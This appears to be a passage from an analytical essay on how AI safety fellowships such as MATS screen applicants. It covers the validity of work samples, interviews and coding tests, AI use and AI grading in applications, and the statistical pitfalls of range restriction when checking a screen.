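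|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Cognitive ability test, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive ability test, this century's studies | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.38 | About 0 |

A gain of 0.66 puts the average admitted person at about the 75th percentile of all applicants, and a gain of 0.84 puts them at about the 80th.

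These figures compare the screen with choosing at random, so a program that already screens sensibly will gain less by switching. They also assume that the program ranks every applicant on one score, that everyone it chooses accepts, and that a validity measured in ordinary jobs holds for its own applicants, which is the least certain assumption.

A program also gains less from a good screen when it comes late in the process. In the summer 2026 round, MATS's streams made offers to about 24% of the people they invited to a work test or interview. The top 24% would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the group's mean score, so a work sample with a validity of 0.33 would raise expected performance by only about 0.4 standard deviations at that point. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the earlier stages have already made these people more alike.

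A better screen also helps more than additional applicants. If MATS doubled its applications without changing their average quality, its selection ratio would fall to 2.85% and the average score of those admitted would rise from 2.0 to 2.3. With a work sample of validity 0.33, the gain would rise from 0.66 to about 0.76. A screen of validity 0.42 would raise the gain to 0.84 with no extra applications. Recruitment helps more when it brings in people stronger than the usual applicant, as Open Philanthropy's personal invitations may have done.

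### Which screens to combine, and when

Schmidt and Hunter recommended combining a work sample with an ability test and gave the pair a validity of 0.63. The revised figures are much lower. A work sample alone has a validity of 0.33. If any two screens correlate at 0.3, the formula for combining predictors shows that adding an ability test raises this to 0.40 with the 2022 estimate for ability, or 0.35 with the estimate from this century's studies. Adding a structured interview instead raises it to 0.47, and adding a job knowledge test to those two raises it to 0.53.

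Ability tests can also exclude some groups disproportionately. Sackett and colleagues report that in US data, Black candidates score on average 0.79 standard deviations below White candidates on ability tests, 0.67 below on work samples and 0.23 below on structured interviews. If 5.7% of the higher-scoring group passed a cutoff, the other group would pass at about a sixth of that rate with a gap of 0.79, and about three-fifths of it with a gap of 0.23. The gaps may differ among AI safety applicants. In an analysis that combined six screens, dropping the ability test lowered validity only from 0.61 to 0.56, so most programs can do without one. Work samples have nearly as large a gap, which is another reason not to rely on them alone.

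Here is a plausible process for 2,000 applicants and about 115 places. The numbers of people and hours are assumptions. The grading time follows Michael and Akash's estimate that a two-hour test takes ten minutes to grade, with two graders for each submission.

| Stage | People | Hours per applicant | Staff hours per applicant | Total applicant hours | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
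| Short form with factual questions | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Machine-scored knowledge test | 1,600 | 1 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Work sample | 400 | 3 | 0.5 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Structured interview, two interviewers | 200 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | | | | 5,000 | 700 |

Someone who completes every stage spends six hours, compared with the 22 that yeedrag spent on MATS. If all 2,000 people took every stage, staff would spend 5,100 hours instead of 700. Writing the tests and training the interviewers would take extra time either way.

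The form should remove only people who are clearly unsuitable, because a program learns little from it. The knowledge test comes next because it predicts later performance fairly well and needs almost no grading. It favors people who have already studied the field, but the program can reduce that advantage by publishing a reading list a month ahead. The test then also partly measures how well people learn. Unsupervised applicants can get the answers from a chatbot, so a program that can't supervise the test should skip it and ask the knowledge questions in the interview. A take-home work sample has a similar problem, which the program has to solve through the design of the task.

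Interviews take the most staff time per person, so they should come last. Interviewers can ask how the applicant did the work sample and why they made particular choices, which call for answers that are hard to fake in a live conversation. The program should request references only for these 200 people. With two referees per person spending 20 minutes each, this would take about 130 hours of referees' time, instead of more than 1,300 for all applicants.

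The final decision should combine the scores from all the stages. A program that ranks its finalists on the interview alone discards most of what it learned from the tests and cannot reach the combined validity of 0.53. That figure is an upper limit even for programs that combine the scores, because people who fail an early stage never take the later ones.

Smaller commitments justify fewer screening stages. A seven-day bootcamp can stop after the form and the knowledge test, since two staff hours of interviewing per applicant is a lot for a one-week place, and staff will see during the bootcamp who should go further. A funder considering two years of graduate study has more at stake and usually can't watch the person work, so references and an interview about past projects are worth the time.

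## Building a work test when applicants use AI

A work test can cover only a small part of a job, so a program first has to choose which part. The best choice is a task that newcomers can attempt but that good workers do better than mediocre ones. For example, most policy applicants could summarize a draft rule on AI chips, but fewer could say how a chipmaker would get around it. A program therefore learns more by asking applicants for the loophole than by asking for a summary.

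The AI company Anthropic has hired dozens of engineers with the help of a take-home test in which applicants make code run faster on a simulated chip. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes the thinking behind it. The test required no specialist knowledge and contained more work than even strong applicants could finish. It also gave applicants many separate chances to show skill, because a test that depends on a single insight leaves much more to luck. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little experience on paper.

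### Length and pay

Applicants often spend far longer on an untimed task than the program intends. ERA asked people to spend at most two hours on its fellowship application, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey reported an average of 6.8 hours, and one reported 20. A timer that starts when the applicant opens the task prevents this.

Longer tests are more reliable, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose a test has k parts, each with a validity of v, and any two parts have a correlation of r with each other. The validity of the total score is

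v·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

*Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, from MATS, reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of a research taste test given to some applicants. If each part had a validity of 0.30, the combined score would have a validity of 0.33, and adding more parts of the same kind could not raise it above 0.375. Two tasks, each with that same validity but correlated at only 0.2, would reach 0.39 together. A program that has time for a second hour of testing should therefore use it for a different kind of task.

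Paying 400 applicants $30 an hour for a three-hour test would cost $36,000. MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, so this would cost less than adding one fellow. A flat fee is better than an hourly rate, which rewards people for taking longer.

### Grading

Graders need a written description of what earns each mark. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) gives an example from a nonprofit in Ghana that places graduates as teachers in rural schools. The nonprofit asks applicants what an excellent education is and how they would provide one. An answer that explains neither gets a 1, a clear definition with a way of achieving it gets a 3, and a 5 also requires specific actions the applicant would take.

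The program should remove names and universities before grading. ERA also recommends having one person grade everyone's answer to the same question, instead of grading whole applications. A harsh grader then affects all applicants equally, and an impressive first answer can't raise the mark for the same applicant's next answer.

Two people should grade at least some of the submissions independently. If they disagree a lot, the scores can't predict performance well, however good the task is. As with supervisors' ratings, the correlation r between two graders estimates the reliability of one grader's marks. Averaging the two graders' marks raises the reliability to 2r/(1 + r), and the test's validity is proportional to the square root of the reliability.

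| Correlation between graders | Validity kept with one grader | Validity kept with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 91% |

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored images, outreach messages and invented acronyms using the same rubrics. The average correlation between their scores was 0.39 for images, 0.28 for outreach messages and 0.23 for acronyms. Research tasks should allow more agreement than acronyms do, but a program would need to check this.

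The check needs enough submissions to estimate the correlation between graders with reasonable precision. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors both scored 24 of 96 essays and divided the rest. With 24 essays, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.81. With 100, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.71. The program should also compare the graders' average marks, because two graders can rank the submissions identically even if one marks everyone lower.

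### The MATS research-taste test

In the summer 2026 round, some MATS streams asked empirical applicants to take the research-taste test, in which they judged a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the grades of the 393 applicants who took the test with the streams' decisions.

| Grade | People | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
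|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test had an AUC of 0.63 for ranking, and the application composite had an AUC of 0.62 among the same people. The two barely correlated (ρ = 0.03), so combining them should help. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the combination had an AUC of 0.67, but the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero.

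The test scores are unlikely to be mostly noise, because the two parts correlated at 0.64. The correlation of 0.03 with the composite probably means that the test measured something the composite didn't, perhaps research taste or clear writing. That correlation may also be higher among all applicants, because MATS had already removed most people with low composites.

Like the composite's AUC, these results concern selection, not research performance. Streams that asked for the test presumably looked at the results, so scores could correlate with ranking even if the test measured nothing useful. The test was also optional, and the applicants who took it had higher composites than the others at that stage. Streams ranked 26% of those who took it, compared with 11% of the others. MATS thinks the AUC would be lower if everyone had taken the test.

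There is even less evidence on the writing test that MATS gave to 82 policy and governance applicants. Ranked and unranked applicants both averaged 3.2 on it. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives an AUC of 0.53, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.69, so the test could be anywhere from useless to moderately good.

### What AI does to written evidence

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored almost exactly as well as the top group. If nobody had noticed, most of them would presumably have received the top grade. Streams still ranked three of the 24.

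AI-written text was common in the application forms too. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, the detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). It flagged about half of the answers to technical governance questions and about a third of those to empirical questions. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose reasoning about AI risks was flagged and 9.7% of those whose reasoning looked human. MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked AI text down or the answers were worse.

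The best evidence on what such text does to hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a cover letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the site's coding jobs. Before language models became common, a letter tailored to the job helped a worker get hired about as much as cutting the bid by $26. Workers who put more effort into their letters were also more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models became common, tailored letters no longer predicted success.

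Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI writing tool that the website introduced in April 2023. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most, so letters became more alike. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started. A fellowship that responds to AI-written essays by giving more weight to degrees and publications will also make it harder for newcomers.

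Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the tool appeared, but they couldn't observe whether employers hired less able people.

### Ban, permit, redesign or supervise

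A ban is the simplest response. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to draft their applications themselves, then lets them polish the draft with Claude, the company's model. It forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise. With clear rules like these, honest applicants at least don't have to guess what others are doing.

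The rule is hard to enforce. Suppose 100 of 400 people break it, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Six honest people are then excluded, and 20 rule-breakers go undetected. If all 20 get the top grade, along with 15% of the honest people, nearly a third of the top scorers will have cheated. Human suspicion isn't a safe substitute for a detector. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they took for AI.

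Allowing AI in a work test makes sense when people use it in the job. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) suggests grading how applicants break down the problem, check the output, and explain and change the result. The finished product alone may show very little about the applicant, as Anthropic found with its engineering test. The test always allowed AI because Anthropic expected a four-hour problem to be too long for a model to solve completely. By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all applicants within the time limit.

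Hume redesigned the test to start where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the time to two hours. That worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any applicant had achieved in two hours. Some colleagues suggested admitting only people who could do much better than Claude did alone. Applicants typically spend half the time reading the problem, and Hume feared they would never catch up with what Claude was doing, so their best strategy might be just to watch.

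Hume first tried replacing the test with a difficult problem from real work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Many engineers had faced similar problems, so the model probably had plenty of relevant training data. Hume then wrote puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language, and Opus 4.5 failed the one Hume tried first. Hume reports that early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work well, but gives no figures.

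The new test is less realistic than the old one. In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, it is closer to a sign of ability than to a sample of the job, so the usual argument for work samples applies less well. Much stronger models have also appeared since January 2026, and they may now be able to solve the puzzles. Few fellowships have an engineer who can write a new test every few months, so most shouldn't rely on finding tasks that AI can't do. They should at least try their task on the best available model before each round. If the model gets top marks, they will learn little about the applicants from their grades.

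Most programs would do better to supervise applicants. Pioneer Academics' *AI in College Admissions* (2026) describes universities that have turned to timed exams and live interviews, and suggests checking only finalists, borderline cases and suspicious applications when there are too many applicants to supervise. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were confident that their methods identified genuine skill. Some had success asking candidates to explain their work live. Applicants can also get help from AI during a video call, so interviewers should ask follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer.

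It is sensible to allow AI in the take-home test and add a 15-minute conversation about the test to the structured interview. The interviewer could change one fact and ask what would follow. For example, they could tell a policy applicant who wrote a memo on chip controls that an allied country has refused to cooperate, or ask an engineer to predict what would happen if the dataset were half as large. The program should score this conversation separately, because using it only to catch cheats would waste most of the information.

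A research-taste test is easier to supervise than a coding project because it can be short. At MATS, the first part alone predicted ranking as well as the whole test did, so a program could give only that part over a supervised video call and lose little predictive accuracy.

### When AI does the screening

Programs also use AI to read applications. At MATS, a language model recommended whether to advance each applicant in each stream they applied to. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended advancing in 97.7% of the cases where a stream went on to rank the applicant. But the model recommended advancing in 91% of all cases, so choosing at random at that rate would have caught 91% of the ranked applicants.

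The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants with a "strong advance", 2.1% of those with a "lean advance" and 0.7% of those with either kind of rejection. But mentors saw the recommendations and may have followed some of them.

There is little evidence on whether the grades behind the MATS composite predict good work. In the summer 2026 round, 87 applicants took a separate take-home test that Anthropic designed. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no correlation between their results and the composite (ρ = 0.05). MATS had already selected these applicants heavily, so the true relationship could be much stronger.

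A randomized experiment provides better evidence that a model can grade essays usefully. Awuah and colleagues divided 697 applicants to the Ghanaian teaching fellowship among human graders, human graders who saw GPT-4's grades, and GPT-4 alone. Different staff, who didn't know how each essay had been graded, then assessed candidates over a full day that included a mock lesson. GPT-4 alone led to 73% more hires than human graders alone. Showing GPT-4's grades to human graders didn't help, largely because they often overruled them.

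Part of that gain may come from more generous grading rather than better judgment. The fellowship invited everyone who scored at least 18 points, and the hiring rates seem to count all applicants, so a more generous grader would produce more hires because more people would be invited. The experiment also measured who passed the assessment day and accepted an offer, not how well they taught.

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every decision. All the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still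 employed after 30 days. Since the last two figures are nearly equal, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as other new hires. The AI interviews therefore helped recruiters find a larger number of acceptable people, but these figures don't show that those people were better.

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to a fellowship's. In two experiments, recruiters chose candidates either from résumés alone or with information from an AI interview. Candidates chosen with the interview information were more likely to pass a final human interview, by 17.5 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second, although the second result could be due to chance. The information helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés reveal little, and most fellowship applicants are junior. The outcome was again an interview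 rather than job performance, and some candidates dropped out instead of taking the AI interview.

Models are less reliable when applicants are similar, as finalists tend to be. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified. Most models chose correctly more than 95% of the time when the difference was large, but many fell below 90% when it was small. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent ones by people. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by using the same model that the program uses for grading. To check for this, the program can have its model rewrite some human-written answers without adding content, and see whether the grades rise.

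Models also tend to give higher marks than experts do, as *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a program shouldn't apply a cutoff designed for human graders to a model's scores. In a work test, a model is safest as a second grader alongside a person. The University of Waterloo does this with its admissions forms, according to Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications*. A trained person and a model score each form independently, and another person reads it if the scores diverge. This takes about half the grading time of having two people score every form, and it shows the program where its model and its graders disagree.

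## Checking whether a screen predicts performance

A program can check its screen by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later perform. The largest public record of this kind in AI safety seems to be a set of 31 analyses that MATS completed in May 2026. The analyses cover five cohorts of applicants and draw on mentors' ratings, reviews of research plans, alumni publications and an alumni survey.

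The analyses are working documents that MATS produced to help design selection for its autumn 2026 cohort. They list known faults in the data, such as two panels of questions being swapped on an application form. MATS tested many relationships without adjusting for the number of tests, and it trusts a result mainly when it recurs in several cohorts. Some of the written summaries also conflict with their own tables, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

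### A coding test that predicted only admission

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7 to 9, the three before summer 2026, took the same commercial coding test. Mentors later rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the coding scores with admission decisions and these ratings.

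| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | ρ with overall rating | ρ with research execution | ρ with mission alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.14 |

A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, those with better coding scores did not get better ratings. MATS calls this a paradox and treats it as significant evidence against using the test in selection.

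Each cohort is too small to show much, but together they cover 198 fellows. The average correlation with the overall rating, weighted by cohort size, is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.06. A sizable positive correlation among fellows is therefore unlikely.

MATS describes the correlations with the four separate ratings as small and inconsistent. That is fair for research execution, but the correlation with mission alignment was negative in all three cohorts and averages about −0.25, which is clearly different from zero. Learning to code is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety. The way MATS chose its fellows is a better explanation, and it also affects how to read the main result.

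### Predicting ratings from the whole application

MATS also tried to predict the ratings from everything it had recorded about each applicant. For cohort 7, it used the coding score, education level, and counts of the skills the applicant seemed familiar with, practiced in or expert in. For cohorts 8 and 9, it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

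| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | What random numbers would explain | Explained after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS summarizes these results as "<25%", which is about right after adjustment, although its raw figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher. The raw figures are too high because a regression chooses the weights that best fit the people in the sample, so it fits their good and bad luck too. With k predictors and n people, random numbers would on average explain k/(n − 1) of the variation. The last two columns assume five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the others, and the last column uses the standard adjustment for this problem. The same weights would probably explain even less of the variation in a new cohort than the adjusted figures suggest.

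The sample sizes are also uncertain. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* lists 37 fellows for cohort 7 and 58 for cohort 8 in the same analysis.

Human judgment produced the most encouraging result. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewers' scores alone explained 16% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. After adjustment, both figures fall to about 12%, a correlation of 0.35, which is quite good for people who had already passed a demanding selection process. Counts of skills that a language model extracted from the same people's applications explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would. MATS notes that this comparison is unfair to the language model because the full 2026 grading system uses much more than these counts.

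References did little to help predict fellows' ratings. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, cohort 9 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others, but knowing about the referee did not improve predictions once the reviewers' scores were available. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning had lower ratings than the others (7.18 versus 7.67), but one such gap could easily be due to chance because seven kinds of referee were compared.

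The summer 2026 cohort had no mentor ratings yet when MATS did this work. The nearest substitute was the outside take-home test that 87 applicants took, a five-hour research engineering task for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and scores on this task, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its interval also includes zero. Earlier stages had narrowed the range of scores, and the task is itself just another test. If the composite measures research judgment, for example, it could predict how well someone does research over a summer without predicting their score on a five-hour engineering task.

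### What the measures of performance are missing

A screen can look useless because the measure of performance it is checked against is poor. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looks for a single factor behind mentors' four ratings of fellows. This factor is the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. It would account for about a quarter of the variation if the ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. In cohorts 6 to 9 it accounted for 60% to 69%, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

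MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every rating. That is probably part of the explanation, since research execution and mission alignment have no obvious reason to be so closely correlated. But good fellows may also be good in several ways. To test this, MATS could compare one mentor's rating of a fellow's skill with another mentor's rating of the same fellow's alignment. Because a halo comes from one mentor's impression, this correlation should be lower than the one within a single mentor's ratings. Some fellows already have more than one evaluation, so MATS may be able to do this without collecting new data. The same data would show how closely mentors agree, which limits how well any screen can predict their ratings.

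Mentors also have no common scale. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors rate very few people, and they usually chose those people themselves. If a fellow gets a 6, the program can't easily tell whether the fellow was weak or the mentor was strict.

For the same reason, the ratings can't show whether selection has improved. Mentors probably judge fellows against others they have known, which would keep the average about the same even if every fellow got better. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts and concludes that changes to the selection process made no visible difference. However, the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 rose from 25% in cohort 8 to 40% in cohort 9, when MATS introduced some central review. That rise could reflect better fellows or more generous mentors.

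MATS has three other measures of how fellows do, and each has its own problems.

Reviewers at MATS grade a research plan that fellows write during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings of the fellows in cohorts 7 to 9. The grades also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published. Because the grades and ratings barely agreed, a screen that predicts one may well fail to predict the other.

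Publications are more objective, but they take time and depend on the project a fellow joins. By the time of the analysis, cohort 9 had had six months to publish, and 14% had done so. Fellows who finished with cohort 6 had had about two years, and 62% had published. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78, which MATS calls a moderate signal. MATS warns that the figures are optimistic because it tested its predictions on the same people it used to make them, but this understates the problem. MATS got an AUC of 0.75 for a group of 87 people, 13 of whom had published. With ordinary regression, nine random numbers fitted to that group would typically give about the same AUC. Applications may contain useful information about who will publish, but this analysis doesn't show that they do.

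The 123 respondents to the alumni survey chose whether to take part. In the MATS table of results, about 95% of them work at an AI safety organization, whereas the program's website says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. The table also lists about 80% of respondents as working at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap a lot or contain an error. According to the summary, alumni credit MATS with connections and a stronger résumé more often than with new skills, but skills come first in the table, with 32 mentions. A survey of former fellows can't show whether the program rejected the wrong people.

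### Student fellowships at Yale and the LSE

On a smaller scale, a student group at Yale also found little correlation between its interview scores and how engaged people later became. Its introductory fellowship on effective altruism was unusually selective. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the group admitted about 15 people each time. After noticing that a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely engaged, McCurdy and Woodside ranked each cohort by later engagement, from becoming president of the group down to dropping out and disappearing, and compared the ranks with the interview scores. The correlations for the four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

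They concluded that they had no evidence that the people they admitted were more likely to engage than those they rejected. They advised other groups with room for more people to stop being selective.

Commenters objected that the analysis covered only people with high interview scores. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the two spring cohorts they had interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them, so the range of scores was not much restricted. They could not usefully compare fellows with rejected applicants, because they knew of only about three rejected people who had later become involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. They also argued that a resource-intensive process needs evidence in its favor, and that even limited evidence of no benefit can justify dropping it.

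The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) later did a similar check and seemed to find the opposite. Its applicants had joined group discussions of four to six people, much like the fellowship's own sessions. Total application scores explained 35% of the variation in the fellows' overall performance. When the group used regression to set the weights for the interview and five written criteria, the figure rose to 69%. Interview scores predicted how well people contributed to discussions, and most of the written criteria predicted nothing. The group considered giving the interview nearly all the weight in future.

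The LSE numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. A correlation of about 0.6 was significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level, which implies there were only about ten fellows. Six random numbers would explain about two-thirds of the variation among ten people, so the 69% is no evidence. The interview is more likely to have worked, because it sampled the activity it was supposed to predict. However, facilitators both ran the interviews and judged the discussions, so some may have kept their first impressions.

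### How selection can hide a valid test

The objection to the Yale analysis also applies to MATS, and a calculation shows how serious it is. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.33 among all applicants, the 2022 average for work samples, and a program admits the top 10% on that test alone. The scores of those admitted are only 0.41 times as spread out as everyone's. The formula that corrects for range restriction also works in reverse. If u is this ratio and r is the validity among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

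u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The result is 0.41 × 0.33 / 0.95, or about 0.14.

With seventy fellows, the program can't distinguish a correlation of 0.14 from zero, since the 95% interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.36. It would have roughly a one in five chance of getting a statistically significant result, and would need nearly 400 fellows for a four in five chance.

McCurdy and Woodside were right that their restriction was milder, but it would still have weakened the correlation. Admitting the top 15 of 22 people would reduce a validity of 0.33 to about 0.23, and admitting 15 of 40, as in their summer cohort, would reduce it to 0.19. If each of the four cohorts had 15 fellows, the average correlation is −0.05, with an interval from about −0.32 to 0.23, so the interviews could have been useless or about as good as a typical work sample. The decision to admit more people still seems sensible,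 because the group had new volunteers to lead discussions and interviews took a lot of time, but those reasons would apply even if the interviews worked.

Most programs select on several traits at once, which can make a useful trait correlate negatively with performance among the people admitted. Suppose coding skill and research taste are unrelated among applicants, performance correlates at 0.2 with coding and 0.5 with taste, and the program admits the top 10% on the sum of the two. Anyone who gets in with a mediocre coding score must have excellent taste, so coding and taste correlate at −0.71 among those admitted. The correlation between coding and performance falls to −0.13, which means the better coders in the program do slightly worse on average, even though coding skill helps.

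Statisticians call this collider bias. It probably explains why better coders at MATS had lower ratings for mission alignment. A weak coder needed some other strength to get in, and commitment to AI safety was one that selectors valued.

The general formula needs three more quantities. Let a be the correlation between the test and whatever the program actually selects on, b the correlation between that and performance, and k the share of variance that selection removes, which is 0.83 when a program admits the top 10%. Then

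correlation among those admitted = (r − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

The term abk can make the result negative. It grows when selectors rely more on the test and when their overall judgment is better.

### What remains of the MATS result

MATS admitted about a tenth of the applicants who had coding scores, and the AUCs imply that those scores correlated at roughly 0.4 with whatever decided admission. Nobody knows how well the whole selection process predicted mentors' ratings, so the table covers two cases, one in which it predicted them modestly and one in which it predicted them well.

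| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Expected correlation among fellows, if selection as a whole has a validity of 0.3 | The same, if selection has a validity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

MATS observed a correlation of −0.09, with an interval from about −0.23 to 0.06. A validity of 0.1 among applicants fits this result well, and 0.2 is possible if MATS selected well overall. The test's validity among applicants may therefore be a little higher than the observed correlation.

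A validity of 0.33 doesn't fit the interval. Part of the gap could come from unreliable ratings, because the 0.33 for work samples includes a correction for them. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow correlated at 0.6, the uncorrected validity would be about 0.26, and the expected correlation among fellows would be between 0.10 and 0.17, which is still above the interval. Range restriction can explain a correlation this low in one cohort of 70, but it can't fully explain three such cohorts in a row.

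The test may also have been too easy. If the average applicant scored 540 out of 600, as yeedrag reported, the test could do little to separate good programmers from excellent ones. No statistical correction would make the scores more useful, because the fault would be in the test itself.

Even so, the result doesn't show that MATS should have ignored coding. If selectors gave the test exactly the right weight, we would expect a correlation near zero among fellows, because those with low coding scores would have other strengths that made up for them. With a selection process of validity 0.5, the expected correlation would be about 0.04. The observed figure is a good reason not to give coding more weight, and a weaker reason to give it less. Without any coding screen, MATS might admit people who program much worse than any of these fellows, and the data can't show how they would perform.

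MATS recommended dropping the test or relying on it less, and has since tried other kinds. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 90-minute assessment in the autumn 2026 round that was mostly about writing good evaluations of AI-generated output. The writer scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range, and still got a place. For the winter 2027 round, MATS lists a coding assessment of three to five hours. The old results can't show whether either new test works, and if MATS changes the test every round, it will never have enough fellows who took the same one to find out.

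### Designs that would give a clearer answer

The simplest improvement is to collect a score without using it. Vanderbilt University did this with the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a standard admissions test. An earlier study of its main biomedical program, *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, concluded that the scores were unlikely to show who would succeed, but acknowledged that it could not observe people who didn't enroll. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* objected that such a study can't show how people with low scores would do, because the program had hardly any.

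Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, avoided this problem by studying a separate Vanderbilt program that recorded students' scores but didn't use them for admission. The students ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and their scores didn't predict how well they did, which makes range restriction a much less convincing explanation. A fellowship could test a new screen the same way by sealing the results until mentors have submitted their ratings. It should tell applicants that the test won't count and pay them for their time.

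A program can also admit some people whatever their scores. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let about 1,000 applicants into pilot training regardless of their selection test scores. Those who had failed the qualifying exam turned out to be poor prospects, which the Army Air Forces could not have learned by training only people who passed.

Dutch medical schools provided a longer natural experiment. From 2000 until 2017, they filled some places through their own selection procedures and the rest through a national lottery that favored applicants with better school grades, according to *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*. Applicants whom a school rejected could still get in through the lottery. *Selection into medicine* reports that selection filled 50% to 60% of the places at Maastricht between 2011 and 2013, so researchers could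 compare selected and rejected applicants in the same classes.

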